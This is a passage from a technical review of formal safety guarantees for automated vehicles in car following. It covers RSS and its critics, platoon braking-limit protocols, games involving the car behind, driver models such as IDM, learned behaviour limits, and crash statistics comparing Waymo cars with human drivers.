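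On a road with uneven grip, both bounds can be wrong at once. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. They calculate gaps for many combinations of grip, with both cars at 25 m/s and a half-second response time. If the lead car can brake at 0.7–1.0 g and the automated car at 0.6–1.0 g, the gap is 40.5 m. If the automated car can brake at only 0.05–0.1 g, the gap is 695 m, which is too long to keep on a dry road as a precaution against ice.

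### Criticism of RSS and the replies

Koopman and colleagues accept the RSS formula for common situations, and their main objection is to its inputs. A proof assumes the bounds on these inputs are certain, but the grip under each tyre varies along the road, the automated car's own brakes can overheat, and any sensor can produce a run of bad readings. Using the worst-case value for every input would make the car drive so cautiously that few people would want it.

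One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, called micro operational design domains (micro-ODDs). One region might be a flat, dry motorway at 54–56 mph and another a steep, icy hill. Each region has its own bounds and proof. The car uses sensors, maps, weather reports and prior expectations to decide which region it is in. When the temperature is near freezing, for example, it might switch to the bounds for ice before it reaches a bridge.

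This makes the gaps practical, but the guarantee now depends on choosing the right region. If a car uses dry-road bounds on a patch of ice it hasn't detected, the proof doesn't apply. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an improvement to have the uncertainty in one place. Their proposal fits the original paper, which allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow. The agreement isn't surprising, since Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye developed RSS, funded their work and employed one of the three authors.

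A broader criticism is that RSS guarantees safety only if other people follow its rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can be absolutely safe. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't escape if they close in, and it can avoid that risk only by staying off the road. This argument is convincing for the cars beside and behind, but not for the car in front, because the automated car can always protect itself by leaving the 95.3 m gap in the last row of the table. The reason to assume a lower b_L for the car in front is to keep traffic moving, which requires a judgement about how much risk to accept.

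Leung and colleagues object that existing safety concepts make rigid assumptions about how people behave in dangerous situations and take little account of context. They propose learning the bounds from driving data. Nistér and colleagues criticise methods, such as RSS, that check lengthways and sideways distances separately. In congested traffic, a car that pushes diagonally into the next lane at low speed fails both checks against the car behind, so these methods would forbid a normal manoeuvre. The Safety Force Field handles both directions together. Their criticism matters for lane changes but not for following in a single lane.

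Hasuo noted that each RSS rule covers one driving scenario, that the number of scenarios is huge, and that people had mostly checked the proofs by hand. Hasuo recommended interactive theorem provers such as KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. A year later, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reported a KeYmaera X proof that the longitudinal part of RSS avoids collisions. The proof carries over to code generated from the model, and monitors derived from the model compare it with simulated driving. This largely resolves the worry about errors in the mathematics of car following, but it can't establish that a particular lead car will stay within b_L.

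Mobileye has also extended RSS to cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019) replaces the original braking pattern, which suits a robotic controller, with one for driver-assistance systems that brake preventively. The guarantee again holds when everyone complies.

### Turning the assumption into an agreement

If the cars can communicate, the lead car can tell the car behind how hard it can brake, or commit to braking no harder than an agreed limit. Mair and Althoff designed a protocol for platoons that does both, and proved it safe even when radio messages are late or lost.

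Two neighbouring vehicles first confirm by radio that they both use the protocol, and the one in front sends its braking limit and other characteristics. Until then, the vehicle behind assumes that the one in front can brake at up to 12 m/s². In the running example, learning that the real limit is 8 m/s² reduces the required gap from 52.5 m to 33.75 m.

Every tenth of a second, each vehicle then checks the acceleration that its ordinary controller wants to use. The check has three steps:

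1. Simulate the vehicle applying that acceleration until the next check and then braking fully to a stop.
2. Simulate the vehicle ahead braking fully from now on.
3. Accept the acceleration only if the two never touch, with allowances for measurement error and the slope of the road.

If the check fails, a fallback controller searches for the highest acceleration that passes. In a simulation with two trucks, the resulting acceleration was usually gentler than braking at 1 m/s², so passengers would barely notice. If no acceleration passes, the vehicle brakes fully. The last successful check showed that this is safe, unless something unexpected has happened since.

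The vehicles can also agree on a common braking limit. The order of steps matters because a change that is safe for one vehicle may endanger its neighbour. Before raising its limit so that it can brake harder, a vehicle must send a request to the one behind, which checks its gap, drops back if necessary, and only then confirms. Before lowering its limit, a vehicle needs no confirmation from the one behind, but must make sure that it can still stop in time itself.

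A lost message can't make this unsafe. If the request or the confirmation goes missing, the vehicle in front keeps its old limit. Timestamps stop a vehicle from acting on outdated confirmations. Mair and Althoff prove that the limit a vehicle assumes for the one in front is always at least as strong as the limit actually in use, so any error makes the gap longer than necessary.

The protocol also helps when a vehicle ahead crashes. If a cut-in makes a collision unavoidable, the affected vehicle brakes fully and sends its predicted collision position to the vehicles behind. They must then either be able to stop before that point or brake fully and send their own warning. The warning gives them earlier notice than brake lights would, but unlike the agreement on limits, it doesn't help if the message fails to arrive.

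An agreed limit on the lead car's braking shifts some of the required space from behind that car to in front of it. In the running example, a limit of 6 m/s² lets the automated car follow at 15 m instead of 33.75 m, a saving of 18.75 m. But the lead car's own stopping distance grows from 56.25 m to 75 m, so it must leave an extra 18.75 m behind whatever is in front of it.

Longer platoons can save space overall. In one example, four cars travel at 30 m/s behind an unknown vehicle that may brake at 12 m/s². From front to back, the cars can brake at 8, 6, 8 and 6 m/s², and each holds its speed for half a second before braking.

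| What the cars know or agree | Total of the four gaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so each assumes 12 m/s² for the vehicle ahead | 172.5 m |
| Each knows the braking limit of the platoon car ahead | 104.25 m |
| All four also agree to brake no harder than 6 m/s² | 97.5 m |

Most of the saving comes from exchanging information. The agreement saves only another 7 m, but it makes all three gaps inside the platoon 15 m. Without it, they would alternate between 33.75 m and 3 m.

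Mair and Althoff tested the agreement in a simulation with three trucks and two cars. The vehicles settled on a common limit after about five seconds and moved closer together. When the vehicle with the weakest brakes left, the others agreed on a stronger limit. The leader later braked fully, and no vehicles collided.

Limiting how hard a platoon's leader may brake makes it harder for the leader to avoid hazards ahead. Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a limit on a vehicle's braking would lengthen its stopping distance and cause more crashes of other kinds, such as single-car crashes. If a deer runs out in front of the platoon, a leader that can brake at 8 m/s² but is limited to 6 m/s² needs an extra 18.75 m to stop from 30 m/s.

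## Accounting for the car behind

Full braking is the automated car's best response to a lead car that brakes hard, but it can cause a collision with the car behind. The driver of that car may react more slowly than the automated car did, and a guarantee that covers only the lead car does not rule out this collision.

Most analyses leave the rear car out because the rules of the road usually blame the following driver for a rear-end crash. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) gives this reason and questions it. Those rules suit human drivers, who see much better ahead than behind, but an automated car need not have this weakness. If it can measure the gap behind, it can account for that gap when deciding how hard to brake.

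### How hard to brake

Suppose the rear car is also travelling at 30 m/s. Its driver takes 1.5 s to react when the automated car brakes, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car also brakes at 6 m/s², it is 9 m/s slower than the rear car when the rear driver starts to brake. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the rear car keeps closing at 9 m/s until the automated car stops. The rear car needs an initial gap of 45 m to avoid a collision. If it starts 25 m behind, it hits the automated car at a relative speed of 9 m/s.

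Gentler braking would prevent this crash, but the automated car would then need more room ahead. The table gives both gaps for the running example, in which the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car responds after half a second.

| Automated car's braking | Gap needed ahead | Gap needed behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.75 m | 45 m |
| 5 m/s² | 48.75 m | 30 m |
| 4 m/s² | 71.25 m | 13.5 m |
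| 3 m/s² | 108.75 m | 6.75 m |

If the automated car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it needs 15 m more space in front and 15 m less behind, so the total stays at 78.75 m. At 4 m/s² and below, the total grows because the rear car brakes so much harder than the automated car that the two come closest while both are still moving.

With a car 25 m behind, the automated car could avoid both collisions by braking at 4 m/s², but only if it had kept a gap of at least 71.25 m to the lead car. It can't choose the gap behind, but it can drop back from the lead car when someone tailgates.

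*Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* shows the same conflict in a simulation of three cars, at speeds up to 6 m/s and gaps of 5 to 25 m. One version of the middle car always brakes at 10 m/s² until it stops. The other follows a smoother driving model and brakes at no more than 4.67 m/s². Hard braking enlarged the part of the safe set that concerns the lead car by 9% and shrank the part that concerns the rear car by 15%. The simulated rear car always brakes at between 3 and 7 m/s², with no reaction time, so hard braking would probably look worse with a real driver behind.

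### Two opponents and one automated car

In that simulation, the rear car is not allowed to accelerate, because otherwise the two outer cars could trap the middle one and no state would be safe. Bahati and colleagues studied this case by putting the automated car between two human-driven cars and treating both drivers as opponents.

Their game has four state variables. Let x and r again be the gap to the lead car and its relative speed. Let x_R be the gap to the rear car and r_R the automated car's speed minus the rear car's, so that a positive r_R means the gap behind is growing. With u, d and d_R for the accelerations of the automated, lead and rear cars, the equations are:

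- dx/dt = r
- dr/dt = d − u
- dx_R/dt = r_R
- dr_R/dt = u − d_R

The automated car fails if either gap reaches zero. Each human driver can choose any acceleration between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², and the automated car can choose any between −2 and 2 m/s².

As in the two-car game, each car's best acceleration depends on the slopes of the value function V. The automated car's acceleration lowers r and raises r_R by the same amount, so its multiplier is ∂V/∂r_R − ∂V/∂r. The car should accelerate when V rises faster with r_R than with r, and brake otherwise.

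Bahati and colleagues found a safe set when the lead car was the only opponent, which is unsurprising because the automated car has the better brakes. When they added the rear car, the safe set was empty.

### Why no state is safe

The emptiness follows from adding the two gaps together. Let S = x + x_R. Its rate of change is r + r_R, and the rate at which that changes is

(d − u) + (u − d_R) = d − d_R

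When the automated car brakes, it widens the gap ahead and narrows the gap behind by the same amount, so its input cancels out of the sum of the two gaps. Only the two opponents, the cars ahead and behind, control that sum.

If the lead car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the rear car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², their relative acceleration is 3 m/s². When all three cars start at the same speed, the total gap, meaning the space ahead of the automated car plus the space behind it, shrinks by 1.5t² metres in t seconds. A total gap of 60 m therefore closes in √40 s, or about 6.3 s, and at least one of the two gaps must reach zero by then. If the automated car starts with 30 m on each side and holds its speed, it collides with both cars at the same moment, each at a relative speed of about 9.5 m/s.

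Being able to brake at 20 m/s² would give the automated car more control over which car it hits first, but it would not prevent a crash, because the automated car's braking doesn't affect the total gap between the lead and rear cars. A longer starting gap only delays the crash, and even a 200 m gap closes in 11.5 s. A lead car that starts out faster than the rear car also only delays it, because a steady relative acceleration of −3 m/s² eventually outweighs any starting speed advantage.

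These equations allow negative speeds, which can make safe states look unsafe in the two-car game. Ruling out negative speeds wouldn't change the conclusion here, because if the lead car stops, the automated car has to stop behind it, and the rear car can still hit the automated car. Limiting the rear car's top speed doesn't prevent this either.

Whether the safe set is empty depends on the time horizon. From equal speeds, the opponents need more than five seconds to close any total gap above 37.5 m, so a five-second computation would find some safe states. To get an empty set, the horizon must be long enough for the opponents to close the largest gaps on the grid. Bahati and colleagues don't report their horizon or grid size, but by the argument from the total gap, a long enough horizon gives an empty set on any grid.

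The result is therefore correct, but it requires the other two drivers to act as if they were working together to cause a crash. The rear driver has to keep accelerating towards a car that is already too close while the lead driver brakes. To get a useful guarantee, a designer has to rule out some of this behaviour.

### A rear driver who follows a model

Bahati and colleagues leave the lead driver free to do anything within the bounds, but make the rear driver follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers follow one another. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce the kinds of traffic jam they had observed on German motorways. In the notation used here, with v_R for the rear car's speed and v for the automated car's, the rear car's acceleration is

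d_R = a·[1 − (v_R/v₀)^δ − (s*/x_R)²]

where s* is the gap that the driver would like to have:

s* = s₀ + max(0, v_R·T + v_R·(v_R − v)/(2√(ab)))

Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, list the meaning of each parameter and the values that Treiber and colleagues suggested:

- a is the greatest acceleration, 0.73 m/s².
- b is a comfortable rate of braking, 1.67 m/s².
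- v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, 120 km/h.
- δ sets how the acceleration fades as the car approaches that speed, and is usually 4.
- T is the time headway the driver wants, 1.6 s.
- s₀ is the smallest gap the driver wants, 2 m.

The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. The car accelerates at a from rest and stops accelerating at v₀. The third term makes the driver brake. It depends on the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, so halving the actual gap makes it four times as large. The desired gap grows with speed and with the closing speed, so the driver brakes earlier when approaching a slower car.

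Bahati and colleagues set s₀ to zero so that crashes remain possible, and let the opponent choose T at each moment between zero and some maximum. They don't give the maximum or their values of a, b and v₀. The examples below use the suggested values, with s₀ = 0 and the rear car at 30 m/s.

If T is 1.6 s and both cars travel at the same speed, the rear driver settles about 82 m behind. The driver brakes at 0.8 m/s² when 40 m behind and at about 4 m/s² when 20 m behind.

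The worst rear driver the model allows has T = 0, meaning the driver wants no headway. At equal speeds this driver accelerates at 0.25 m/s², even with the bumpers almost touching. But accelerating creates a closing speed, which increases the desired gap. When closing at 5 m/s, the driver brakes at about 0.7 m/s² when 60 m away and at 3.5 m/s² when 30 m away. If the automated car held its speed, constant braking at 0.42 m/s² from 30 m would be enough to avoid a collision, so even this driver brakes far harder than necessary.

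The argument for an empty set no longer holds, because the rear car's acceleration now depends on the gap behind the automated car and on the closing speed, both of which the automated car can change. If it slows down, the gap shrinks and the rear driver brakes. Once the rear car is braking harder than the lead car, the total starts to accelerate outwards. The automated car can therefore make room for itself by braking early enough. With this rear driver, Bahati and colleagues found a non-empty safe set. They plot it but don't give its size.

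### How much depends on the driver model

The Intelligent Driver Model almost rules out rear-end crashes by design. Albeaik and colleagues prove a minimum for the gap, which applies if the following car doesn't start out faster than the car ahead and the model's equations keep a solution. The gap then never falls below its starting value or

s₀·√(a/(a + B)),

whichever is smaller, where B is the hardest braking of the car ahead. With the suggested values and B = 6 m/s², the second number is 0.66 m. The bound doesn't contain T, so an opponent who controls only T could never cause a rear-end crash from such a start. The bound is proportional to s₀, which is why setting s₀ to zero makes crashes possible again.

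Setting s₀ to zero also prevents a stopped car from reversing, because every term in the desired gap then contains the rear car's speed. Albeaik and colleagues show that with a positive s₀, a stopped car reverses if its gap is shorter than s₀. In one simulation with a 1 m gap, the car's speed went to minus infinity after about a second. Such short gaps can occur after lane changes and at motorway entrances.

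The model sets no limit on braking. At equal speeds with a 10 m gap and T = 1.6 s, the formula requires about 17 m/s², roughly twice what most cars can do. Bahati and colleagues say they kept the rear car's acceleration within realistic bounds, but don't give the bounds. Suppose the rear car could brake no harder than 1.5 m/s², the limit for the lead car. If the cars started at equal speeds and the lead car braked fully, the rear car would start braking late and stay faster than the lead car. The total would keep shrinking until the lead car stopped, which never happens in the four-variable equations. The non-empty set therefore suggests that the rear car could brake harder than the lead car, or that the horizon was short.

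The formula also needs the rear car's own speed, which is not one of the four variables and can't be calculated from relative speeds alone. A complete version of the game needs a fifth variable, which would make the grid about a hundred times larger. The paper doesn't explain how the computation avoided this.

The printed rule for the opponent's choice of T seems to have a sign error. When the rear car is closing in, its driver brakes least if T is zero, but the rule sets T to the closing speed divided by 2√(ab), up to the maximum, which can double the desired gap. For a car closing at 5 m/s from 60 m away, T would be about 2.3 s and the driver would brake at 3.5 m/s² instead of 0.7 m/s². This may be only a misprint, but if the program used the same rule, the rear driver braked harder than a worst-case driver would, and the computed safe set is too large.

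The name Bahati and colleagues give T, "safe reaction time", is also misleading, because in the formula T is a preferred headway. The modelled driver responds instantly to every change, whatever T is. No value of T represents the driver in the earlier example, who took 1.5 s to react, or a driver looking at a phone. Adding a true reaction delay would be a more useful test, because a late response is what turns the automated car's hard braking into a crash.

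Bahati and colleagues call the paper work in progress and acknowledge that a chosen model will sometimes fail to capture what people do, depending on the driver and the circumstances. But their result shows that the designer doesn't have to restrict both drivers, as long as the rear driver reliably responds to a shrinking gap.

### Other roles for the rear car

Researchers have given the rear car several other roles, and the required gaps depend heavily on which one the designer picks. The next table compares some of them when all three cars start at 30 m/s. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s², and the automated car immediately brakes at 6 m/s². If the rear car brakes, it also brakes at 6 m/s².

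| What the rear car may do | Gap needed ahead | Gap needed behind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the analysis leaves it out | 18.75 m | none |
| Bump the automated car once, at up to 3 m/s | 34.5 m | none |
| Brake fully at the same moment | 18.75 m | any gap above zero |
| Brake fully 1.5 s later | 18.75 m | 45 m |
| Keep accelerating | no gap is enough | no gap is enough |

The single bump from behind comes from the 1997 PATH game of Lygeros and colleagues. They include the rear vehicle mainly to separate the automated car and the car ahead from the rest of the traffic. The vehicles bounce apart without losing energy, so the automated car gains the whole closing speed. In the running example, a bump at a closing speed of 3 m/s raises the automated car's speed to 33 m/s and nearly doubles the gap it needs ahead.

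This keeps the game solvable by hand, because the rear car needs no state variables of its own. But being hit from behind no longer counts as a failure, so the guarantee only prevents that impact from causing a second collision, with the lead car. The guarantee holds however the rear driver drives, as long as any impact is below the limit. It doesn't cover the earlier example, where the rear car hit at 9 m/s, three times the limit in the table.

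Alam's thesis extends its two-truck game to three trucks, with the middle and last trucks on one team against the lead truck. The middle truck's best choice depends on both gaps, as in the game with two opponents, but the last truck now helps by braking. If the last truck can brake as hard as the middle truck and starts braking at the same moment, it needs almost no gap. Alam derives the best strategies for three trucks but computes safe sets only for two, because each extra truck adds two state variables.

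It is reasonable to assume that trucks sharing a radio link and a control system will cooperate. That assumption is much less reasonable for a car outside the platoon, and the last truck will often have one behind it.

*Provably Safe Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* goes further and makes every vehicle cooperate, including the leader. The only opponent is bounded disturbances, such as gear changes, side winds and imperfect brakes. The controller must prevent collisions for all time while keeping the platoon's speed and length within set limits. The length limit also stops the last car from avoiding a collision by dropping far back.

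In one example, seven cars, each 4.5 m long, travel at 13–17 m/s. The distance from the front of the first car to the front of the last may not exceed 30 m, which leaves an average gap of at most half a metre. A central controller can guarantee that the cars never touch if disturbances in each half-second step change each car's speed by at most 0.29 m/s and its position by at most about 7 cm. Three cars at the same density can tolerate speed disturbances of only 0.23 m/s per step. The paper attributes the difference to coordination, which benefits a longer platoon more.

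Such short gaps are possible because each car in the platoon signals the others whenever it brakes. The guarantee depends on all the cars running compatible software and receiving each other's data, and it doesn't cover a human driver who follows the last car.

For ordinary traffic, the most useful assumption is probably the one in the fourth row of the table, that the rear driver may respond late but then brakes at some minimum rate. A designer can compare both the delay and the braking rate with how people drive. But the automated car can't enforce the 45 m gap. If the rear driver comes closer, the automated car can only lengthen the gap ahead and plan to brake more gently. If the lead car brakes hard before that extra gap has opened, the automated car may have to choose between hitting the lead car and being hit from behind.

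### How often automated cars are struck from behind

If automated cars brake harder or less predictably than people do, other drivers should run into them more often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared crashes of driverless Waymo taxis with those of human drivers in the same US cities between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles.

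In those years Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make the comparison fairer, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each Waymo crash and kept those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported. They found the following rates of two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles.

| Role in the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
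|---|---|---|---|
| Struck the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The human rates for striking and being struck are equal because every rear-end crash has one car in each role. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead far less often than human drivers did, which is what a safe following distance should achieve. They were also struck from behind 40% less often, but this is based on only 13 crashes, and the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The data give no sign that driverless cars are struck from behind more often than human drivers, and weakly suggest the opposite.

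A person was presumably driving the car behind in almost all of these crashes, whether it hit a Waymo or a human-driven car, so any real difference must come from how the car in front behaves, or from where and when it drives. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes of all types happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues left freeways out for both groups. The result could be different at 30 m/s, the speed in the running example.

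The rates also don't separate cars that braked sharply from cars that were waiting at a red light. The Waymo was stationary before impact in 28 of the sample's 64 Waymo crashes of all types. A car that has been standing still for some time can't have caused the crash by braking too hard. To test the trade-off between the two gaps directly, researchers would need data on the rear gap and the automated car's braking in the seconds before each impact.

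More miles would at least narrow the interval. Waymo reports that the total had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, more than five times the distance in the study. If the rates stayed the same, that distance would give about 70 crashes from behind and an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.76.

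## Replacing the worst case with a model of the driver

To avoid the long gaps that the worst case requires, many researchers replace the fixed bound with a model of what the driver will probably do or wants to do. In the running example, if the lead car never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the automated car needs a gap of only 1.5 m instead of 33.75 m, even with its half-second delay.

If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the automated car hits it about 0.6 s later at a relative speed of 4.2 m/s. The table shows the same calculation for other assumptions.

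| Assumed limit on lead braking | Gap | Impact speed if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | 4.2 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 3.75 m | 5.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 25.7 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 33.75 m | no collision |

A slightly wrong assumption leads to a harder crash than a very wrong one, because the longer gap gives the speed difference more time to build up. But the 1.5 m gap would cause many more crashes, since drivers surely brake harder than 4 m/s² far more often than they brake harder than 7 m/s². To judge a driver model, a designer needs to know both how often drivers brake harder than it assumes and what happens when they do.

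### A separate limit for each driving mode

A driver who is turning left is unlikely to swing right a moment later. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* uses this to set tighter limits on what the other car may do. Li and colleagues collected about 4,300 predicted actions of cars at a T-intersection and a roundabout. A clustering algorithm sorted them into six driving modes: slowing down, driving steadily, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round the roundabout. Each mode limits the other car's acceleration and turning rate to the range found in its cluster. Li and colleagues solved the worst-case game once for each mode and once with only the car's physical limits.

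On the road, the automated car repeatedly predicts the other car's path and assigns it to a mode, or uses the physical limits if no mode fits. The automated car drives normally while the value function for that mode is positive, and otherwise the mode's safety controller takes over. Each solution takes hours to compute, so the car looks up stored results.

Within a mode, the other car can't force a collision as long as it keeps to the mode's limits. Li and colleagues turn this guarantee into a probability of safety by multiplying the probability of the predicted path by the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the method guarantees safety with probability 0.72, assuming perfect models and measurements.

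That number is reliable only if the two estimates behind it are. The predictor's own confidence estimate may be too high. The formula for the mode probability, as printed, gives a mode more weight when the action lies closer to the edge of its range, which looks backwards. The result also applies to a single prediction, and the car keeps making new ones. If each of 100 independent predictions had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 37%.

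A change in the driver's mode can also put the automated car in danger. Suppose the lead car can brake at up to 1 m/s² in the steady mode and up to 4 m/s² in the slowing mode. In the running example, these limits require gaps of 15 cm and 1.5 m, respectively. An automated car 50 cm behind a steady driver is safe under the first limit, but it is in the unsafe set for the second as soon as the driver starts to slow down.

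The simulations don't test this, because the other car followed its predicted path exactly. The automated car drove at a target speed of 2 m/s. There were 32 approaches to within 0.5 m without a safety controller, two with the mode-specific sets and one with the physical limits. The benefit of prediction was a smoother drive. In five of the six test cases, the automated car strayed less from its planned path on average. In the sixth, it moved towards the kerb to avoid the other car, and the kerb controller then pushed it further off course.

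### Limits learned from safe drivers

The limits can also vary continuously with the state. Leung and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with limits set by hand. In their example, each car's acceleration limit falls from its full value at top speed to a fifth of that value at the lowest speed.

If the lead car in the running example followed this rule, with 30 m/s as its top speed, it would start braking at 8 m/s² but ease off to 1.6 m/s² by the time it stopped. The safe gap would fall to 12.4 m. Few drivers ease off like this in an emergency. If the lead car instead kept braking at 8 m/s², the automated car, starting from that gap, would hit it at about 7.8 m/s.

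In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) learned the limits from recordings of cars weaving through each other's paths on a highway. They assume that safe drivers never get into a position where they can't avoid a collision. For each state, the learning program looks for the smallest set of actions that still contains every action the drivers took.

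To make the search manageable, they describe the set with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast a car may approach an unsafe state. A simple version for car following would require

d − u + (k₁ + k₂)·r + k₁k₂·x ≥ 0

where x, r, d and u have the same meaning as in the equations of motion. The formula applies one rule twice. The gap may not shrink faster than k₁ times its size, and the margin by which it meets this limit may not shrink faster than k₂ times its own size. The program would fit k₁ and k₂ to the data. The solver then plays the usual game, except that the other driver may choose only actions that the learned formula allows.

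Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5 per second, the cars travel at equal speeds, and the automated car holds its speed. The formula then limits the lead car's braking to 8.4 m/s² when the automated car is 33.75 m behind, 2.5 m/s² at 10 m, and only 0.4 m/s² at 1.5 m. The assumption is thus that a driver brakes more gently the closer the car behind gets. This is reasonable for two drivers who are weaving side by side and can see each other, but not in a single lane, where a driver who brakes for a deer isn't looking in the mirror and the assumption would make tailgating look safe.

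The method again guarantees that there is no collision if the other driver stays within the learned limits, but it does not give the probability that the driver will do so. Leung, Veer and colleagues found their limits less cautious than other common safety concepts, and suggest using them to evaluate how safe a drive was. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses barrier functions to infer from driving data how drivers share the responsibility for avoiding a collision.

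Learned limits are least reliable in emergencies, because recordings of safe drivers contain no crashes and probably few near misses. Even in ordinary driving, drivers will eventually brake harder than anyone did in the data set. If a data set contains N independent samples, the next sample has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding them all. For the 2,365 samples in the intersection data of Li and colleagues, that chance is 1 in 2,366. At ten independent samples a second, a driver would exceed the limit about once every four minutes. Successive samples from one driver aren't independent, so the real rate could be very different, but a limit drawn tightly around a few thousand samples is unlikely to hold for years of driving.

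More recordings would only partly help. Leung and colleagues point out that a recorded drive may not show how safe a situation was or what else the driver could have done. They propose asking people to label such situations.

### Estimating the risk inside the unsafe set

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the worst-case unsafe set and uses a driver model only inside it. Outside the set, the program reports that the cars are safe and skips the remaining steps. Inside it, a neural network uses the last two seconds of driving to forecast the other car's acceleration over the next two. The program then calculates how likely that car is to be at each point on a grid, and from this the probability of a collision. If the probability exceeds a threshold, for example 5%, the automated car has to change its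 plan or warn the driver.

The forecast is a bell curve over possible accelerations. Because the network may be wrong, the program multiplies the curve's width by a factor β. It uses five values of β, from 1/3 to 3, and applies Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that best fit the car's latest movements. The curve therefore narrows when the forecasts are accurate and widens when the car moves unexpectedly.

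The network was trained on recordings of German motorways that contain no safety-critical events, so Wang and colleagues simulated some. In one, the automated car was travelling at 30 m/s when another car, 15 m ahead and travelling at 25 m/s, started to move into its lane. They collided about four seconds later. After 1.4 s, the estimated collision probability was about 20% with the five values of β, 10% without the adjustment, and 5% with an older method based on fixed rules. When the other car travelled at 27 m/s, there was no collision. The older method's estimate still rose above 40%, while the estimate with five values peaked at 3%, raising no false alarm.

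No formal guarantee remains inside the unsafe set. Outside it, the worst-case guarantee still holds, though apparently only under mild limits on the other car's behavior. The forecasts limit its braking to 5 m/s², and Wang and colleagues match the limits in the worst-case calculation to those in the forecasts.

The estimate also only approximates the probability of a collision, because the program calculates the chance that the cars overlap at each of five moments and then combines the results as if they were independent. If there is a 4% chance that the cars overlap at all five moments, and otherwise they never do, the formula gives 18% instead of 4%.

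The two-second forecast also misses dangers that develop more slowly. If the lead car in the running example brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by only 16 m in two seconds. A gap of 25 m is unsafe, but the estimated collision probability would be zero even if the network assigned a probability of 1 to the lead car being about to brake fully.

The weighting of β depends only on past observations. In the tests with steady driving, it settled on the narrowest curve. If a lead driver holds a steady speed for ten minutes and then makes an emergency stop, the forecast will be narrowest just before the stop.

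### Learning a driver's limits on the road

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns separate acceleration limits for each nearby driver during the drive. The program draws an ellipse around the forward and sideways accelerations it has seen from that driver, and enlarges the ellipse if a new acceleration falls outside it. It then calculates every place the other car could reach in the next four seconds using accelerations inside the ellipse.

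The planner computes two trajectories at once. The nominal trajectory assumes that the other cars keep their present velocity, while the contingency trajectory avoids every place they could reach. Both must be identical for the first 0.4 s, so the automated car can start along the more efficient nominal trajectory and still be able to switch to the contingency.

In the main test, the automated car drove through recorded motorway traffic in which another car paused partway through a lane change and then abruptly cut in. Each planner was tested in 33 runs. The automated car never collided with either learned limits or fixed limits of 3 m/s², but it averaged 19.3 m/s with the learned limits and only 15.8 m/s with the fixed ones. When it relied on constant-velocity predictions alone, it collided in 27% of runs. All the runs used the same scene with small variations, so they give little evidence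 of how often the method would fail in other traffic.

The proofs guarantee safety only while every driver stays inside the learned ellipse. By the time an ellipse has to grow, the driver has already done something the last plan did not allow for. The proofs also require that an interval longer than the planning horizon pass without updates, and that one planner parameter be set differently than in the main comparison.

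Yang and colleagues deliberately began with a small ellipse, which allowed accelerations of at most 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards. In four seconds, a car within this limit can fall no more than 1.6 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. The lead car in the running example, braking at 8 m/s², falls almost 64 m behind.

They note that an initial ellipse containing the worst case would make the method consistent with worst-case analysis. But the method never shrinks an ellipse, so the program would learn nothing, and the contingency trajectory would always have to avoid the full worst-case set.

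### DualShield

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, keeps the worst-case game and tries to reduce its drawbacks through better planning. It combines the value function with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plan. At each step, the planner samples 2,000 control sequences and moves towards those with the lowest cost. It needs no training data.

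The planner uses the value function to penalize any plan that would enter the unsafe set if the other cars kept their current velocity. Before the car acts, a safety filter uses the same function to make the smallest change to the chosen control that keeps the value from falling too fast, whatever the other drivers do within their bounds.

In simulation, an automated car attempted U-turns on a quarter-scale road with two other cars. Each of the other drivers was randomly cooperative, oblivious or adversarial. In 100 trials, DualShield completed every U-turn without a collision. A diffusion planner without the value function collided in 10% of trials. A different planner that used the value function avoided all collisions but completed only 80% of its U-turns.

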